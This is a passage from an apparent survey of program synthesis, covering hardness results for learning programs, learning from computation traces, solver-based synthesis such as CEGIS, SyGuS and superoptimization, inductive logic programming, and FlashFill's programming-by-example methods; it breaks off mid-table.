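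Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that the number of examples needed to learn a program depends on the program's length, not on how long it runs. A short program can carry out a very long computation, so in principle a learner could acquire almost any useful function from a modest amount of data. They add that nobody can hope to do this efficiently for all short programs, because finding the right one is intractable and some take unlimited time even to run.

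A learner can sometimes save computation time by using more examples than the minimum. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such trade-offs exist, assuming that certain problems in NP have no efficient solution. But synthesizers do not improve steadily as users supply more examples, because a lack of examples is not the only obstacle. An enumerative synthesizer with 694,000 examples still has the same 10³⁰¹⁰ candidates to search.

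### Why a shortcut is unlikely

A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. Suppose an unknown program takes a string of 10,000 bits and outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, a function called a parity. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of positions it could use, as many as there are programs of 10,000 bits. But each example gives a linear equation in 10,000 unknowns, one for each position. With little more than 10,000 examples, a computer can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, the usual method for simultaneous equations, without trying the candidates one by one.

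Cryptography gives the best reason to think that no such method works for programs in general. In the encryption system RSA, anyone can encrypt a number m by using the public numbers e and n to compute c = mᵉ mod n (the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n). Only the holder of a secret number d can reverse this, by computing m = cᵈ mod n. A program that receives c and returns the last bit of m is short. In Python it is essentially `pow(c, d, n) % 2`, which fits into about 4,300 bits when d and n are 2,048-bit numbers. According to the sample formula, about 300,000 examples would be enough to learn it with 99% accuracy.

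An attacker can make these examples without knowing d, by encrypting random numbers and noting their last bits. If a synthesizer could efficiently find a short program that fits them, the attacker could predict the last bit of a new message and, by a known method, recover the rest. So if RSA is secure, no efficient synthesizer can find every short, fast program from examples.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published proofs of such results in 1994. Joshi and colleagues explain that if RSA is secure, or if certain large numbers are hard to factor, then some very simple circuits cannot be learned efficiently. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and each unit only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The result applies even to learners that only try to do noticeably better than a coin toss. It also holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so returning a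 large neural network in place of the original small circuit does not help.

Other researchers have tried to prove hardness from the weaker assumption that P and NP differ. One much-studied question is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* (Murray and Williams, 2017) defines it as deciding whether a function has a circuit of size at most k, given the number k and a table of the function's outputs for all its inputs. A circuit is a network of logic gates, in effect a program without loops. The table fully specifies the function's behaviour, so any difficulty lies in the search for a small circuit.

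In the partial version of the problem, some of the outputs are missing, so the table is a set of examples. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this version is NP-hard, so an efficient (possibly randomized) algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Hirahara also proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, settling a question Ker-I Ko raised in 1990. When Hirahara wrote, it was still unknown whether the version with complete tables is NP-hard.

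Parities, by contrast, are hard for one popular method and easy for another. A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. This works only if the direction depends on the function the network is supposed to learn. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested networks on parities of randomly chosen input bits. Each network had a hidden layer with ten units per input bit, enough to represent every parity. Learning became harder as the inputs grew longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

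The reason is that a nearly correct parity is useless. If a guess has the right status for 29 of 30 positions and the wrong one for the last, it gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, just like a guess that is wrong about every position. Any two different parities are uncorrelated in this way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured how much the gradient varies, on average, from one target parity to another, and proved that this variance is at most

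G² / 2ᵈ,

where d is the number of input bits and G limits how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. With 30 bits, the bound is about a billionth of G². The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever parity the network is meant to learn. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

The difficulty comes from the random choice of positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, where there are no hidden positions to find. The theorem also does not rule out every use of gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches of examples and starts from carefully designed weights, which do not depend on the target parity. When the starting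 weights are ordinary and the gradient is averaged over many examples, it contains too little information to guide the search.

### Learning from the steps of a computation

A learner can avoid much of this difficulty if it sees how the program reaches its answers. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images at once, each with a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to report whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One version of the network learned only from the final answers, while the other also learned from the slope of each line. The second version trained much faster, with 2,500 training steps compared with 20,000 for the first. With more images per example, the gap widened until the first version made no progress.

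The 30-bit parity shows why intermediate steps help. Suppose the hidden set contains 15 positions, and each example includes a trace that gives the running result (odd or even) after each of them. The first entry in the trace depends on one input bit, and each later entry depends on the previous entry and one more bit. The learner can therefore find the positions one at a time, testing at most 30 possibilities for each, or 15 × 30 = 450 in total. Without the trace, there are about a billion possible sets of positions, and a nearly correct set scores no better than any other wrong one.

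Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, turned this idea into a general theorem about models that write out a sequence of tokens (symbols or pieces of text), each based on the input and the tokens so far. Even if each token comes from a simple linear rule, which cannot compute the parity of two bits in one step, the model can carry out any efficient computation over the full sequence. It can also learn such a computation efficiently from traces, because predicting each token is a separate, easy learning problem. For parities over n bits, the number of intermediate tokens need only grow logarithmically with n.

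Shortening the trace makes each step harder to learn. If a step can combine k bits, a parity over n bits needs only about n/k steps, but the difficulty of learning each step with known gradient methods grows exponentially with k. Malach trained a network without attention, which most language models use to relate distant pieces of text, on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right. The training sequences spelled out almost the whole multiplication algorithm, so the network had to learn the steps but didn't have to discover the method.

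Malach's theory allows a different rule at every position in the sequence, so the number of examples needed grows with the length of the computation. Joshi and colleagues assume that the same rule produces every token, as in an actual language model. They apply this to Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each machine follows a table that gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move for each internal state and each symbol it may read. A machine with 100 states and three symbols has 300 entries in its table, and there are about 10⁸³³ possible tables. But every step in a trace reveals one entry, so the learner only has to copy the entries it sees. Entries that don't appear in a large enough random sample of traces are unlikely to be needed later.

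Joshi and colleagues also prove that traces can make an intractable learning problem easy. They consider a rule that repeatedly compares a weighted sum of the most recent bits with a threshold and appends the result as a new bit. Finding the weights from traces is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, but no algorithm can learn the rule efficiently from the final answers alone if the cryptographic assumptions hold. The same contrast appears in RSA. A common way to compute cᵈ goes through the bits of d, squaring the current result each time and also multiplying by c whenever the bit is 1, so anyone who sees the intermediate results can read off the secret number d bit by bit.

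Later work has focused on how many traces a learner needs. For some classes of rules, the bound of Joshi and colleagues still grows slowly with the length of the trace. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that other researchers have since removed this dependence, but with a larger factor elsewhere in the bound. Such results matter when traces are hard to obtain, but the larger question is where the traces come from. Malach stresses that the complexity remains, since somebody has to supply a record of the target's internal computation, which may be difficult or impossible. A program can generate its own traces, but whoever has the program may not need to learn it. People can write out how they multiply numbers or fill in a form, which is why programming by demonstration uses such records. The inputs and outputs of an unknown program do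 not include one.

### Whether ordinary programs are easier

A common objection to hardness theorems is that they are about the worst case. Hirahara and Nanashima point out in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard theory of learning requires a learner to succeed for every function in a class and for every distribution of examples, both of which are worst-case requirements. NP-hardness is also about the worst case, so even if P ≠ NP, problems in NP may be easy on typical inputs. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, whether P ≠ NP would be enough to make secure cryptography possible is a long-standing open question.

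The objection has less force against the results on cryptography and parities, because they concern random choices. An RSA key is hard to find even though nobody picked it to be unusually difficult, and gradient descent fails on almost every long parity. *One-way Functions and Partial MCSP* (Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general result about average difficulty, which Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020. Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Liu and Pass showed that these functions exist exactly when it is hard, on average, to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. So if cryptography works, no efficient algorithm can reliably find this length, even for random strings.

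Still, random strings and secret keys are very unlike the programs people usually want. Cryptographers design their functions so that partial knowledge of the key is of no use. Ordinary programs often have parts that do something recognisable on their own, and Probe used this when it learned from programs that removed only some of the brackets. Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. A payroll program may be long because it contains hundreds of arbitrary tax rates, but a learner can work out each rate separately if it can see which employees the rate applies to. A parity over 30 bits needs only 30 bits to describe its positions, but no position can be confirmed by itself.

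So the theorems don't establish how the computation needed to find a program grows with its length for the kinds of programs people write. Researchers could measure this by testing a synthesizer on real programs of increasing length, all written after the synthesizer and its training data were fixed. They would give it only examples of each program's behavior and record how much computation it needs to find a program that also works on new inputs. If each added operation kept multiplying the computation needed, ordinary programs would share the difficulty of the worst cases, at least for that synthesizer. If the computation grew much more slowly over a wide range of lengths, the worst cases would poorly predict how hard ordinary programs are to find.

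Researchers could learn more from the comparison by repeating it with descriptions or traces as well as examples. A synthesizer that succeeds only with this extra help would be consistent with the theorems, because most of them are about learning from inputs and outputs alone. Researchers could also insert a random parity into ordinary programs and gradually lengthen the parity, to check whether the experiment can detect a difficulty that theory predicts. Success on a broad family of programs would show that the family is tractable, but failure could always mean that nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

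## Constraint solvers, counterexamples and logic programs

A SAT solver looks for a choice of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. This problem is NP-hard, but a solver often needs only seconds for a formula that describes a real circuit or piece of software. SMT solvers extend the method to formulas about integers, binary numbers and other data. Engineers use both kinds of solver to check designs against specifications. Researchers in program synthesis also use them, by writing the search for a program as a formula. The solver can then rule out large groups of programs without building any of them.

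### Candidates and counterexamples

Synthesis from a complete specification φ comes down to the statement

∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x))

In words, there is a program P such that, for every input x, the specification holds for x and the output P(x). SMT solvers are good at finding values that meet a fixed list of conditions, but they are much slower and less reliable when those values have to work for every possible input.

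Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) avoids the problem by alternating between two simpler searches. The first looks for a program that is correct on a short list of inputs, and the second looks for a counterexample, an input on which that program fails, to add to the list. The process ends either when no counterexample exists, so the program is correct on every input, or when no program fits the list, so the search space contains no solution.

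A task from *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011) is small enough to work through by hand. The program must turn off the rightmost 1 in a binary number, so 01100 becomes 01000. It may use two components once each: one subtracts 1, and the other is the operation &, which puts a 1 only where both of its arguments have a 1. There are six ways to connect them. Three of the six compute x − 1, one returns x unchanged, and two compute x & (x − 1). CEGIS could go as follows:

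| Round | Inputs on the list | Program found | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x | 00001, which gives 00001 instead of 00000 |
| 2 | 00001 | x − 1 | 01100, which gives 01011 instead of 01000 |
| 3 | 00001, 01100 | x & (x − 1) | none exists |

The last program works because subtracting 1 turns the rightmost 1 into a 0 and the zeros after it into 1s, and & then turns those new 1s back into 0s.

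A solver works from one formula that describes all six programs, although a person could try them one by one. Each component has a number for the line it occupies, and each argument has the number of the line that supplies its value, with 0 standing for the input x. Five such numbers determine the program. The formula requires the components to occupy different lines and every argument to come from an earlier line.

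Suppose the solver puts the subtraction last and considers the input 01100. The result has to be 01000, so the subtraction must start from 01001. But the only values available are x and x & x, which are both 01100. The solver records that the subtraction cannot come last, which eliminates two of the six programs. With a dozen components, a conflict between two or three choices eliminates every program that makes those choices.

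The list of inputs usually stays short because one counterexample tends to rule out many wrong programs. Gulwani, Jha and colleagues ran CEGIS on 25 tasks with 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit input has over four billion possible values, but no task needed more than 14 rounds.

### Filling holes and connecting components

Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced CEGIS in 2006 with Sketch, a system in which the programmer writes most of a program and leaves holes for the solver. Emina Torlak gives a minimal example in lecture slides on program synthesis. The programmer wants a fast way to compute x × 4 and writes x << ??, where << shifts a binary number to the left and ?? is the hole. Sketch replaces the hole with an unknown number n and turns each input into a condition. The input 0 gives 0 << n = 0, which is true for every n. The input 1 gives 1 << n = 4, so n must be 2.

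A solver can return a wrong program if the test input is uninformative. In *A Program Synthesis Primer* (2017), for example, the correct constants for a program with two holes are 0 and 1. When the solver has to satisfy only one test, it fills the holes with 14 and 15, which pass that test but are wrong in general.

The Berkeley group that worked on Sketch says it synthesized block ciphers in 2006 and, in 2008, lock-free lists, which several processors can change at once without waiting for each other. Such code is hard to get right, but the length of a finished sketch is a poor measure of how much the solver did, because the programmer supplies the algorithm and the solver searches only for the contents of the holes.

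Gulwani, Jha and colleagues wanted the solver to find the algorithm too. Their synthesizer, Brahma, starts from a specification and a library of components. It may use each component once, so a program with three additions needs three copies of addition in the library. Brahma describes the connections between components by line numbers, as in the worked example, and the size of its formula grows with the square of the number of components. When the library for the rightmost-1 task grew from two components to seven, Brahma's formula became less than four times as large, and its running time rose from 0.11 to 0.33 seconds. Sketch's formula for the same task became 242 times as large, and its running time rose from 0.27 to 165 seconds.

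The 25 tasks came from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of clever tricks with binary numbers. Brahma solved all of them, including these:

| Program | Lines | Rounds | Total time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sign of a number | 4 | 4 | 6 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| Test for a power of two | 6 | 5 | 46 seconds | 0.072 seconds |
| Cycle through three values | 8 | 5 | 28 seconds | 0.042 seconds |
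| Count the 1s | 10 | 8 | 28 minutes | 0.103 seconds |
| Round up to a power of two | 12 | 9 | 4 minutes | 0.062 seconds |
| Upper half of a product | 16 | 11 | 46 minutes | 0.184 seconds |

Given one hour per task, Sketch failed on 9 of the 25. AHA, which enumerates programs, failed on 12, including every program longer than four lines. Brahma itself was limited by the search, since checking took a tiny part of the total time.

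Brahma could solve the first 17 tasks, none of which needs more than four lines, with the same 12 components. For the longer programs, a person added components to the library. Knowing the components in advance removes a large part of the search, as tailored grammars did for the enumerative synthesizers.

*Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* describes one programmer's attempt to rebuild Brahma with a different solver. The new version solved each of the first 20 tasks within an hour, often faster than the original, but it solved none of the last five. One of those was the eight-line program that Brahma had found in 28 seconds. An earlier version failed to find the ten-line program that counts 1s after running for nearly three days. The programmer could not explain why the failures began so abruptly. Program length is therefore only a rough guide to what a solver can find, because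 much depends on the particular solver and the details of the formula.

Finding a shortest program was harder still, because a synthesizer has to prove that no shorter program works. The rebuilt version took half a second to find a solution to the first task and 109 seconds to find a shortest one.

### A competition for synthesizers

Syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS) is a standard format that lets researchers test different synthesizers on the same problems. Each task consists of a logical formula that the solution must satisfy and a grammar that defines which expressions it may contain. Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Search-based Program Synthesis*, give the example of finding the maximum of two numbers. The formula requires f(x, y) to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. If the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, there is no solution. If it also allows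 conditional expressions, "if x ≤ y then y, else x" solves the task.

The format has had an annual competition since 2014, and its collection had more than 1,500 tasks by 2018. The collection includes tasks from the 2013 contest, which the team Unagi won using 3,000 hours of computing. No entrant solved any of these in 2014, but in 2017 entrants solved all of them, most in under ten seconds.

The largest solution that Alur and colleagues report also comes from the maximum problem. In 2014, one solver solved it for three numbers and none solved it for four. By 2017, solvers could handle 21 numbers, producing an expression with 1,621 nodes in 2,100 seconds. The expression is correct for all integers, unlike the even longer program that CVC4 produced by memorising a set of examples.

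But its parts have at most three nodes each, because the useful expressions for the maximum of 21 numbers are single variables and the useful conditions compare two variables. EUSolver, which won the general track in 2017, joins small expressions with if-conditions, as Unagi did, and arranges them with a standard machine-learning method for building decision trees. A solver can therefore find a very large program if it can find the parts separately and has a simple way to combine them.

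The competition's solvers did best on tasks with one unknown function, a complete specification, a narrow grammar and no names for intermediate results. It also helped if the specification always called the function with the same arguments. A requirement such as f(x, y) = f(y, x) makes a task harder because it relates two different calls. Linear arithmetic with conditions was easy despite its broad grammar, as was finding facts that stay true throughout a loop. The competition did not include recursive programs because its format did not let a function call itself.

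### Superoptimization as a test of scale

Superoptimization is the cleanest test of how long a program these methods can find, because an existing program serves as the specification and the result's length can be counted in instructions. Henry Massalin's original superoptimizer, built in 1987, enumerated instruction sequences up to a chosen length and kept the shortest one that matched the target program on test inputs. According to Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, such exhaustive methods could find sequences of up to about four instructions in a reasonable time.

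Phothilimthana and colleagues measured the limits on two processors in 2016. On ARM, a widely used type of processor, existing enumerative search reached three instructions within an hour, and their own LENS algorithm reached five. LENS reached 12 on the GreenArrays processor, where only one instruction has operands, so there are far fewer choices at each step. Of the 22 tasks that at least one method could solve, solver-based search solved 12 and LENS solved 20. On the tasks that both solved, LENS was on average 52 times as fast.

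To handle longer code, the researchers improved one short stretch of instructions, or window, at a time. The surrounding instructions determine which values can reach the window and which of its results are used later, so a replacement has to be correct only for those values and results. With windows, LENS produced an optimal or nearly optimal ARM program of 16 instructions within ten minutes. A combined system, which ran enumerative, solver-based and random searches side by side, shortened a fragment of 27 instructions to 19 in about 11 minutes. It started each improvement from a working program, so no single search had to find all 19 instructions.

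The solver was still useful in the combined system because it could find unusual constants. In one fragment, it replaced two instructions with a single one that used the number 248. An enumerative search then used the same constant to shorten the code further. *Minotaur* (2023) combines the two methods in one superoptimizer, which enumerates instructions and uses a solver to find the constants.

Instruction counts also depend on the processor's instruction set. Brahma took 46 minutes to find a 16-line program that computes the upper half of a product. On ARM, the combined system took two seconds to find a single instruction for the same task, while a standard compiler's optimized code used 11 instructions.

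*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2025) tested whether newer solvers performed better, using the task of finding short programs without branches that sort a fixed number of values. Sorting three values takes 11 instructions, not counting those that move values to and from memory. CEGIS with an SMT solver found such a program in 25 minutes, while a SyGuS solver found none within the five-hour limit.

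Chuffed, a different type of constraint solver, took less than a second, but only with two extra rules, which excluded consecutive comparisons and mirror-image versions of the same comparison. Without them, it took almost four minutes. A further rule against reading empty registers should have made the search smaller, but it slowed Chuffed to 54 seconds.

Sorting four values takes 20 instructions, which raises the number of possible programs from about 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰. Ullrich and Hack gave each general tool that had solved the smaller task a week on a machine with a terabyte of memory, and none found a solution. Checking cannot explain the failure, because each program needs only 24 tests. The programs only compare and move values, so one that sorts every ordering of four different numbers sorts any four numbers.

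Ullrich and Hack's own enumerative search solved the task in 2.4 seconds on an ordinary computer. It merges partial programs that have the same effect and counts how many different orderings are left after each instruction. It discards any partial program that leaves more orderings than the best one from the previous step. With this rule, the search also took only 11 minutes to find a program of about 33 instructions that sorts five values. But the count only measures progress in sorting, so another task would need its own measure. The rule can also discard a shortest program, so proving that 19 instructions are too few to sort four values required a full search, which took two weeks.

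Superoptimizers still work on small pieces of code. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha (2026), in *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization*, say superoptimizers can take hours, which keeps them out of everyday compilation. They ran Souper, a superoptimizer that uses CEGIS, on one file of the compression library zlib to remove safety checks, such as tests that an index lies within an array. Souper ran for 2.4 hours and removed none, while their own tool, ODeSSy, removed eight in 20 seconds.

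ODeSSy uses an SMT solver to prove that an existing safety check can never be triggered, and then deletes the check. It doesn't search for new code. Across 17 benchmarks, the median proof took 7.8 milliseconds. Souper was not designed to remove safety checks, so the comparison is weak evidence of its general ability, but it is consistent with the results from Brahma, where proving something about a given piece of code took far less computation than finding the code.

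Superoptimizers are also limited because each discovery generally improves one fixed fragment with particular constants, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) points out. A replacement that works for the number 8 may be an instance of a rule for all powers of two, but somebody still has to find and prove that rule.

Language models can rewrite whole assembly programs, though usually without proof that the new version is equivalent. *SuperCoder* (2025) tested 23 models on a benchmark of 8,072 programs and found that most achieved no meaningful speed-up. After further training by trial and error, the paper's own model produced programs that passed the tests 95.0% of the time and ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the output of gcc, a standard compiler, at a high optimization setting. This approach handles longer code than solver-based methods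 but gives less certainty, because passing tests is weaker evidence than a solver's proof of equivalence.

### Learning logical rules

Inductive logic programming uses a similar process of elimination to learn rules from positive and negative examples. A rule has a head, which is its conclusion, and a body, which lists its conditions. *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022) describes the conditions as literals, meaning simple statements or their negations. Two rules are enough to define an ancestor:

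ancestor(x, y) if parent(x, y)

ancestor(x, z) if parent(x, y) and ancestor(y, z)

The second rule is recursive, since its body mentions ancestors again. As *Tensor Logic* (2025) notes, a system that learns these rules from a small family database can then answer questions about chains of any length and about people who were not in the database. Recursion causes less trouble here than in ordinary code because a simple logic language such as Datalog cannot create new objects, so applying the rules repeatedly always reaches a point where no new facts appear.

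Popper, a system built by Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel, repeatedly generates a set of rules, tests it on the examples and turns any failure into a constraint on later attempts. Suppose it has to learn what an ancestor is from examples that give the right answer for every pair among four people. Alice is a parent of Bob, Bob of Charlie and Charlie of Dana. Popper might first generate "x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of y". This rule is too narrow because it doesn't cover Alice and Charlie. Adding conditions to it can only make it narrower, so Popper eliminates every one-rule program that does so.

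Popper's next attempt might be "x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of someone". This makes Bob an ancestor of Alice, so it is too broad. Adding more rules can never remove a false conclusion, so Popper eliminates every program that contains this rule. A constraint solver tracks the remaining programs and supplies the smallest one next. Popper eventually reaches the two correct rules. CEGIS would have added the pair Alice and Charlie to its list of inputs, but Popper already has all the examples and instead uses each failure to rule out programs by their structure.

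Long rules remain difficult because the number of possible bodies grows quickly with length. With ten relations between pairs of objects and five variables, there are 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 possible literals. They can form about 2.6 million bodies with three literals and 2 × 10¹⁷ with ten. Many of these are duplicates under different variable names, and each failure eliminates a share of the rest. For example, if a body with a single literal is too narrow, the system can exclude every one-rule program whose body contains that literal, which is 4% of those with ten literals. It must still go through a great many such failures before it can reach a long rule.

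*Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules*, published by Céline Hocquette and colleagues in 2024, avoids this problem for some rules. Suppose a drug works only if its molecule has several separate features. A small rule that tests for one feature accepts all the working drugs but also some that don't work. A small rule that tests for another feature accepts a different set of failures. Joining the two gives a rule that accepts only molecules with both features. The system can therefore find small rules first, then use a solver to choose a combination that excludes all the negative examples. This method learned rules with more than 100 literals.

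Twenty-five features with four literals each would make a rule of 100 literals, but the search for each feature involves only four. The features can share only the variables in the rule's head, such as the molecule. Joining doesn't help with a rule that describes a chain of 100 atoms, where each literal shares an atom with the next, because the rule can't be split into such parts. The 100-literal rules and the SyGuS expression with 1,621 nodes could grow so large because a solver can find each of their small pieces without knowing the rest.

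### Programs that are hard to check

A solver can usually check a candidate program in a fraction of a second if the code is short and has no loops, so when synthesis of such code times out, the search is the cause. Other programs are hard to check even when the candidate is correct.

Neither Brahma nor LENS handles loops. A solver can deal with a loop by writing out the loop's body once for each repetition, so a loop over the bits of a 32-bit number becomes 32 copies of the same code. If the number of repetitions has no upper limit, this method proves the program correct only for inputs that need no more repetitions than there are copies.

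A proof for all inputs needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop begins another repetition. Alur and colleagues explain how to look for one with SyGuS. Take a loop that adds m to n, where m is not negative. It starts with i = m and j = n, and while i is above 0, it takes 1 from i and adds 1 to j. The invariant is

i + j = m + n and i ≥ 0

The invariant is true at the start, and each repetition keeps it true. When the loop stops, i must be 0, so j must be m + n. Checking these three steps is easy once the invariant is known, but finding the invariant is itself a synthesis problem. To create a new loop and prove it correct, a synthesizer has to find both the loop and its invariant.

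Arithmetic can also keep the check from producing an answer. If formulas only add integer variables and multiply them by fixed numbers, an algorithm can settle every question about them. No algorithm can do this once formulas can multiply variables by each other. Limiting numbers to 32 or 64 bits makes the problem decidable, because there are finitely many cases, but it can still be very hard. For example, a short formula can express the condition that two whole numbers above 1 multiply to n, but finding those numbers when n is as large as the numbers used in RSA would break the encryption.

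A synthesizer can sometimes avoid this kind of reasoning. Gulwani, Jha and colleagues included two arithmetic tasks, one of which was to compute x³¹ with seven multiplications. Brahma solved the x³¹ task in about five minutes, after a reformulation removed the need to reason about products of variables. Sketch, which translates everything into true-or-false variables, ran out of time on both tasks.

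Even quick solver checks slow a synthesizer down if it needs one for every candidate. Brahma's checks took between 3 and 184 milliseconds, which would allow about 5 to 330 candidates a second. One of Phothilimthana and colleagues' random searches could test about 20,000 a second by executing them on a few inputs. Synthesizers therefore reject most candidates by running them and use the solver only on those that pass.

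Such a filter works only if a full check follows. Ullrich and Hack used Chuffed to search for a program that sorts four values, and it found none in a week when the program had to be correct on all 24 orderings. It found one in 23 minutes when they required only some of the orderings, but every program it found this way was wrong on at least one of the others.

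## Programming by example in small languages

FlashFill, which Microsoft introduced in Excel 2013, was the best-known success of program synthesis before language models. It usually finds a program from one or two examples in well under a second, which suits spreadsheet users, who won't write a logical specification or wait an hour for a solver. It is fast because its designer chose a language in which a synthesizer can work backwards from the output.

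*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the language and the prototype. Gulwani had studied online help forums for Excel, where people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples, and exchanges with experts could take days. In one thread, a user needed to pull phone numbers out of untidy lines. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", and the second looked for the first hyphen, but both failed on other rows. The third worked by looking for groups of three, three and four characters with hyphens between them.

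A FlashFill program joins pieces of text, each of which is either a constant or a stretch of the input between two positions. The program can find a position by counting characters from either end or by the text on either side of it, as in "just before the first number". Copying from that position to the end of the cell extracts "15Z" from "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z" and "3.6 OZ" from "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ". Programs can also contain simple loops, and conditions at the top level. One program that tidies phone numbers checks whether a cell contains three separate numbers and, if it doesn't, adds the area code 425.

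The patterns that describe the surrounding text are sequences of items such as "some digits" or "a hyphen", and they cannot express a choice like "a comma or a full stop". Gulwani left such choices out because the synthesizer has to list every pattern that matches the text around a position, which it could not do efficiently in a richer pattern language.

### Storing millions of programs in a small graph

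FlashFill collects nearly all the programs that fit the examples so that it can compare them later. It stores them in a version space algebra, a structure that keeps the parts the programs share and records how those parts combine.

In a simplified language without loops or patterns, a program can find a position in a string by counting from the left end, the right end or the space. Given the example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", the synthesizer looks for ways to copy "Smith" by describing where the word starts and ends. There are three descriptions of each position, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 ways to copy the word. The synthesizer stores the start and end descriptions in separate lists, which takes 3 + 3 = 6 entries. With 100 descriptions of each position, 200 entries would represent 10,000 ways. This works because any start description can be combined with any end description.

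The same idea works for joining pieces. A graph has a point before each of the nine characters in "Smith, J." and one after the last, with an arrow from every point to every later point. Each of the 45 arrows represents the text between its two points and carries a list of the ways to produce that text. A program is a route from the first point to the last, with one item chosen from the list on each arrow along the route.

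Each of the graph's 45 arrows has one entry for a constant. There are also 18 possible copies from the input: the 15 substrings of "Smith", the "h" in "John", the "J" and the space. Each copy takes six entries, so the graph has 45 + 18 × 6 = 153 entries, which together represent 35,105,125 programs.

When the user adds "Ada Lovelace" → "Lovelace, A.", the synthesizer builds a second graph and intersects the two, which keeps only the programs that appear in both. In the simplified language, 339 programs remain, and some are still wrong. One copies the surname in two pieces, split after the sixth character of the cell, so it fails on "Christopher Lee", where the surname starts after that point.

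If no program without conditions fits every example, FlashFill splits the examples into groups and adds conditions, as Unagi did in the 2013 contest.

*Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) extended the method to tasks that look up words in tables. Its data structures averaged 600 symbols in size and typically represented 10²⁰ programs each.

### Working backwards through an operator

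*FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015) turned this method into a general framework, now called PROSE. A designer supplies a language and, for most of its operators, a witness function. Given the output an operator must produce, this function computes what the operator's arguments must produce.

For "Smith, J.", the search could go as follows:

1. The witness function for joining lists the eight places where the output could be cut in two. If the first part is "Smith", the second must be ", J.".
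2. The witness function for copying finds "Smith" in the input, between positions 5 and 10.
3. The witness function for positions lists the descriptions of position 5, such as "five characters from the left" and "just after the first space". It then does the same for position 10.

Each step replaces a problem with smaller ones of the same kind, whereas an enumerative search builds a great many programs that produce the wrong output and then rejects them. The same smaller problem comes up in many ways, so PROSE solves it once and saves the answer. This produces the graph of arrows without any special code.

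Some operators have too many possible inputs to enumerate. If a program filters a list and must return [50, 0], the original list could be any list that contains 50 and then 0, with any other elements before, between or after them. The witness function therefore passes down only this weaker requirement. Once the search has found a candidate list, say [50, −3, 0], a second witness function requires a filter condition that is true of 50 and 0 but false of −3.

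PROSE made synthesizers much quicker to build. Before it, Gulwani had needed a year to build a robust prototype of FlashFill, and the Excel team spent another six months turning it into a product. Polozov and Gulwani report that industrial collaborators used PROSE to rebuild four existing tools in one or two months each, when the originals had taken seven to nine. Part of this saving probably came from knowing in advance which language would work.

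### Choosing among the programs that fit

A fast search does not solve the second of the field's two basic difficulties, working out what the user wants. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web pages with their numbers of visits, and wanted to keep the number only for pages in a folder called "pictures". The prototype filled in the column correctly, but its program checked whether the address contained six slashes instead of looking for the word "pictures". Exactly the right pages happened to have six slashes. The program would have failed on a page stored directly in the folder, because that page's address has only five.

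FlashFill first deals with ambiguity by ranking the programs. Gulwani's original rules ranked programs higher for having fewer pieces, for copying text instead of using constants, and for finding positions by pattern instead of by counting. The last two rules lower the rank of the program that always prints "Smith, J." and the one that cuts at the sixth character.

Rishabh Singh and Gulwani later trained a ranking function on tasks with several examples each. They labelled a program correct if it fitted every example of its task and incorrect if it fitted only some. Training then adjusted feature weights so that at least one correct program would score higher than all the incorrect ones. According to Gulwani and colleagues, FlashFill needed an average of 1.44 examples per task with this function, compared with 4.18 when it chose the smallest program.

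The surrounding data can also help in choosing between programs that fit the user's example. In *Programming by Examples*, Gulwani and Jain consider a user who wants "1993" from "Missing page numbers, 1993". Both "take the first number" and "take the last number" fit. If the next row is "64-67, 1995", the first program returns 64 and the second returns 1995. The second is the better guess because its outputs all look like years.

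Tests of these systems give a fairly consistent picture of how many examples they need:

| Tasks | Examples needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 string tasks from help forums and the Excel team | At most 10, given in at most 4 rounds | Gulwani |
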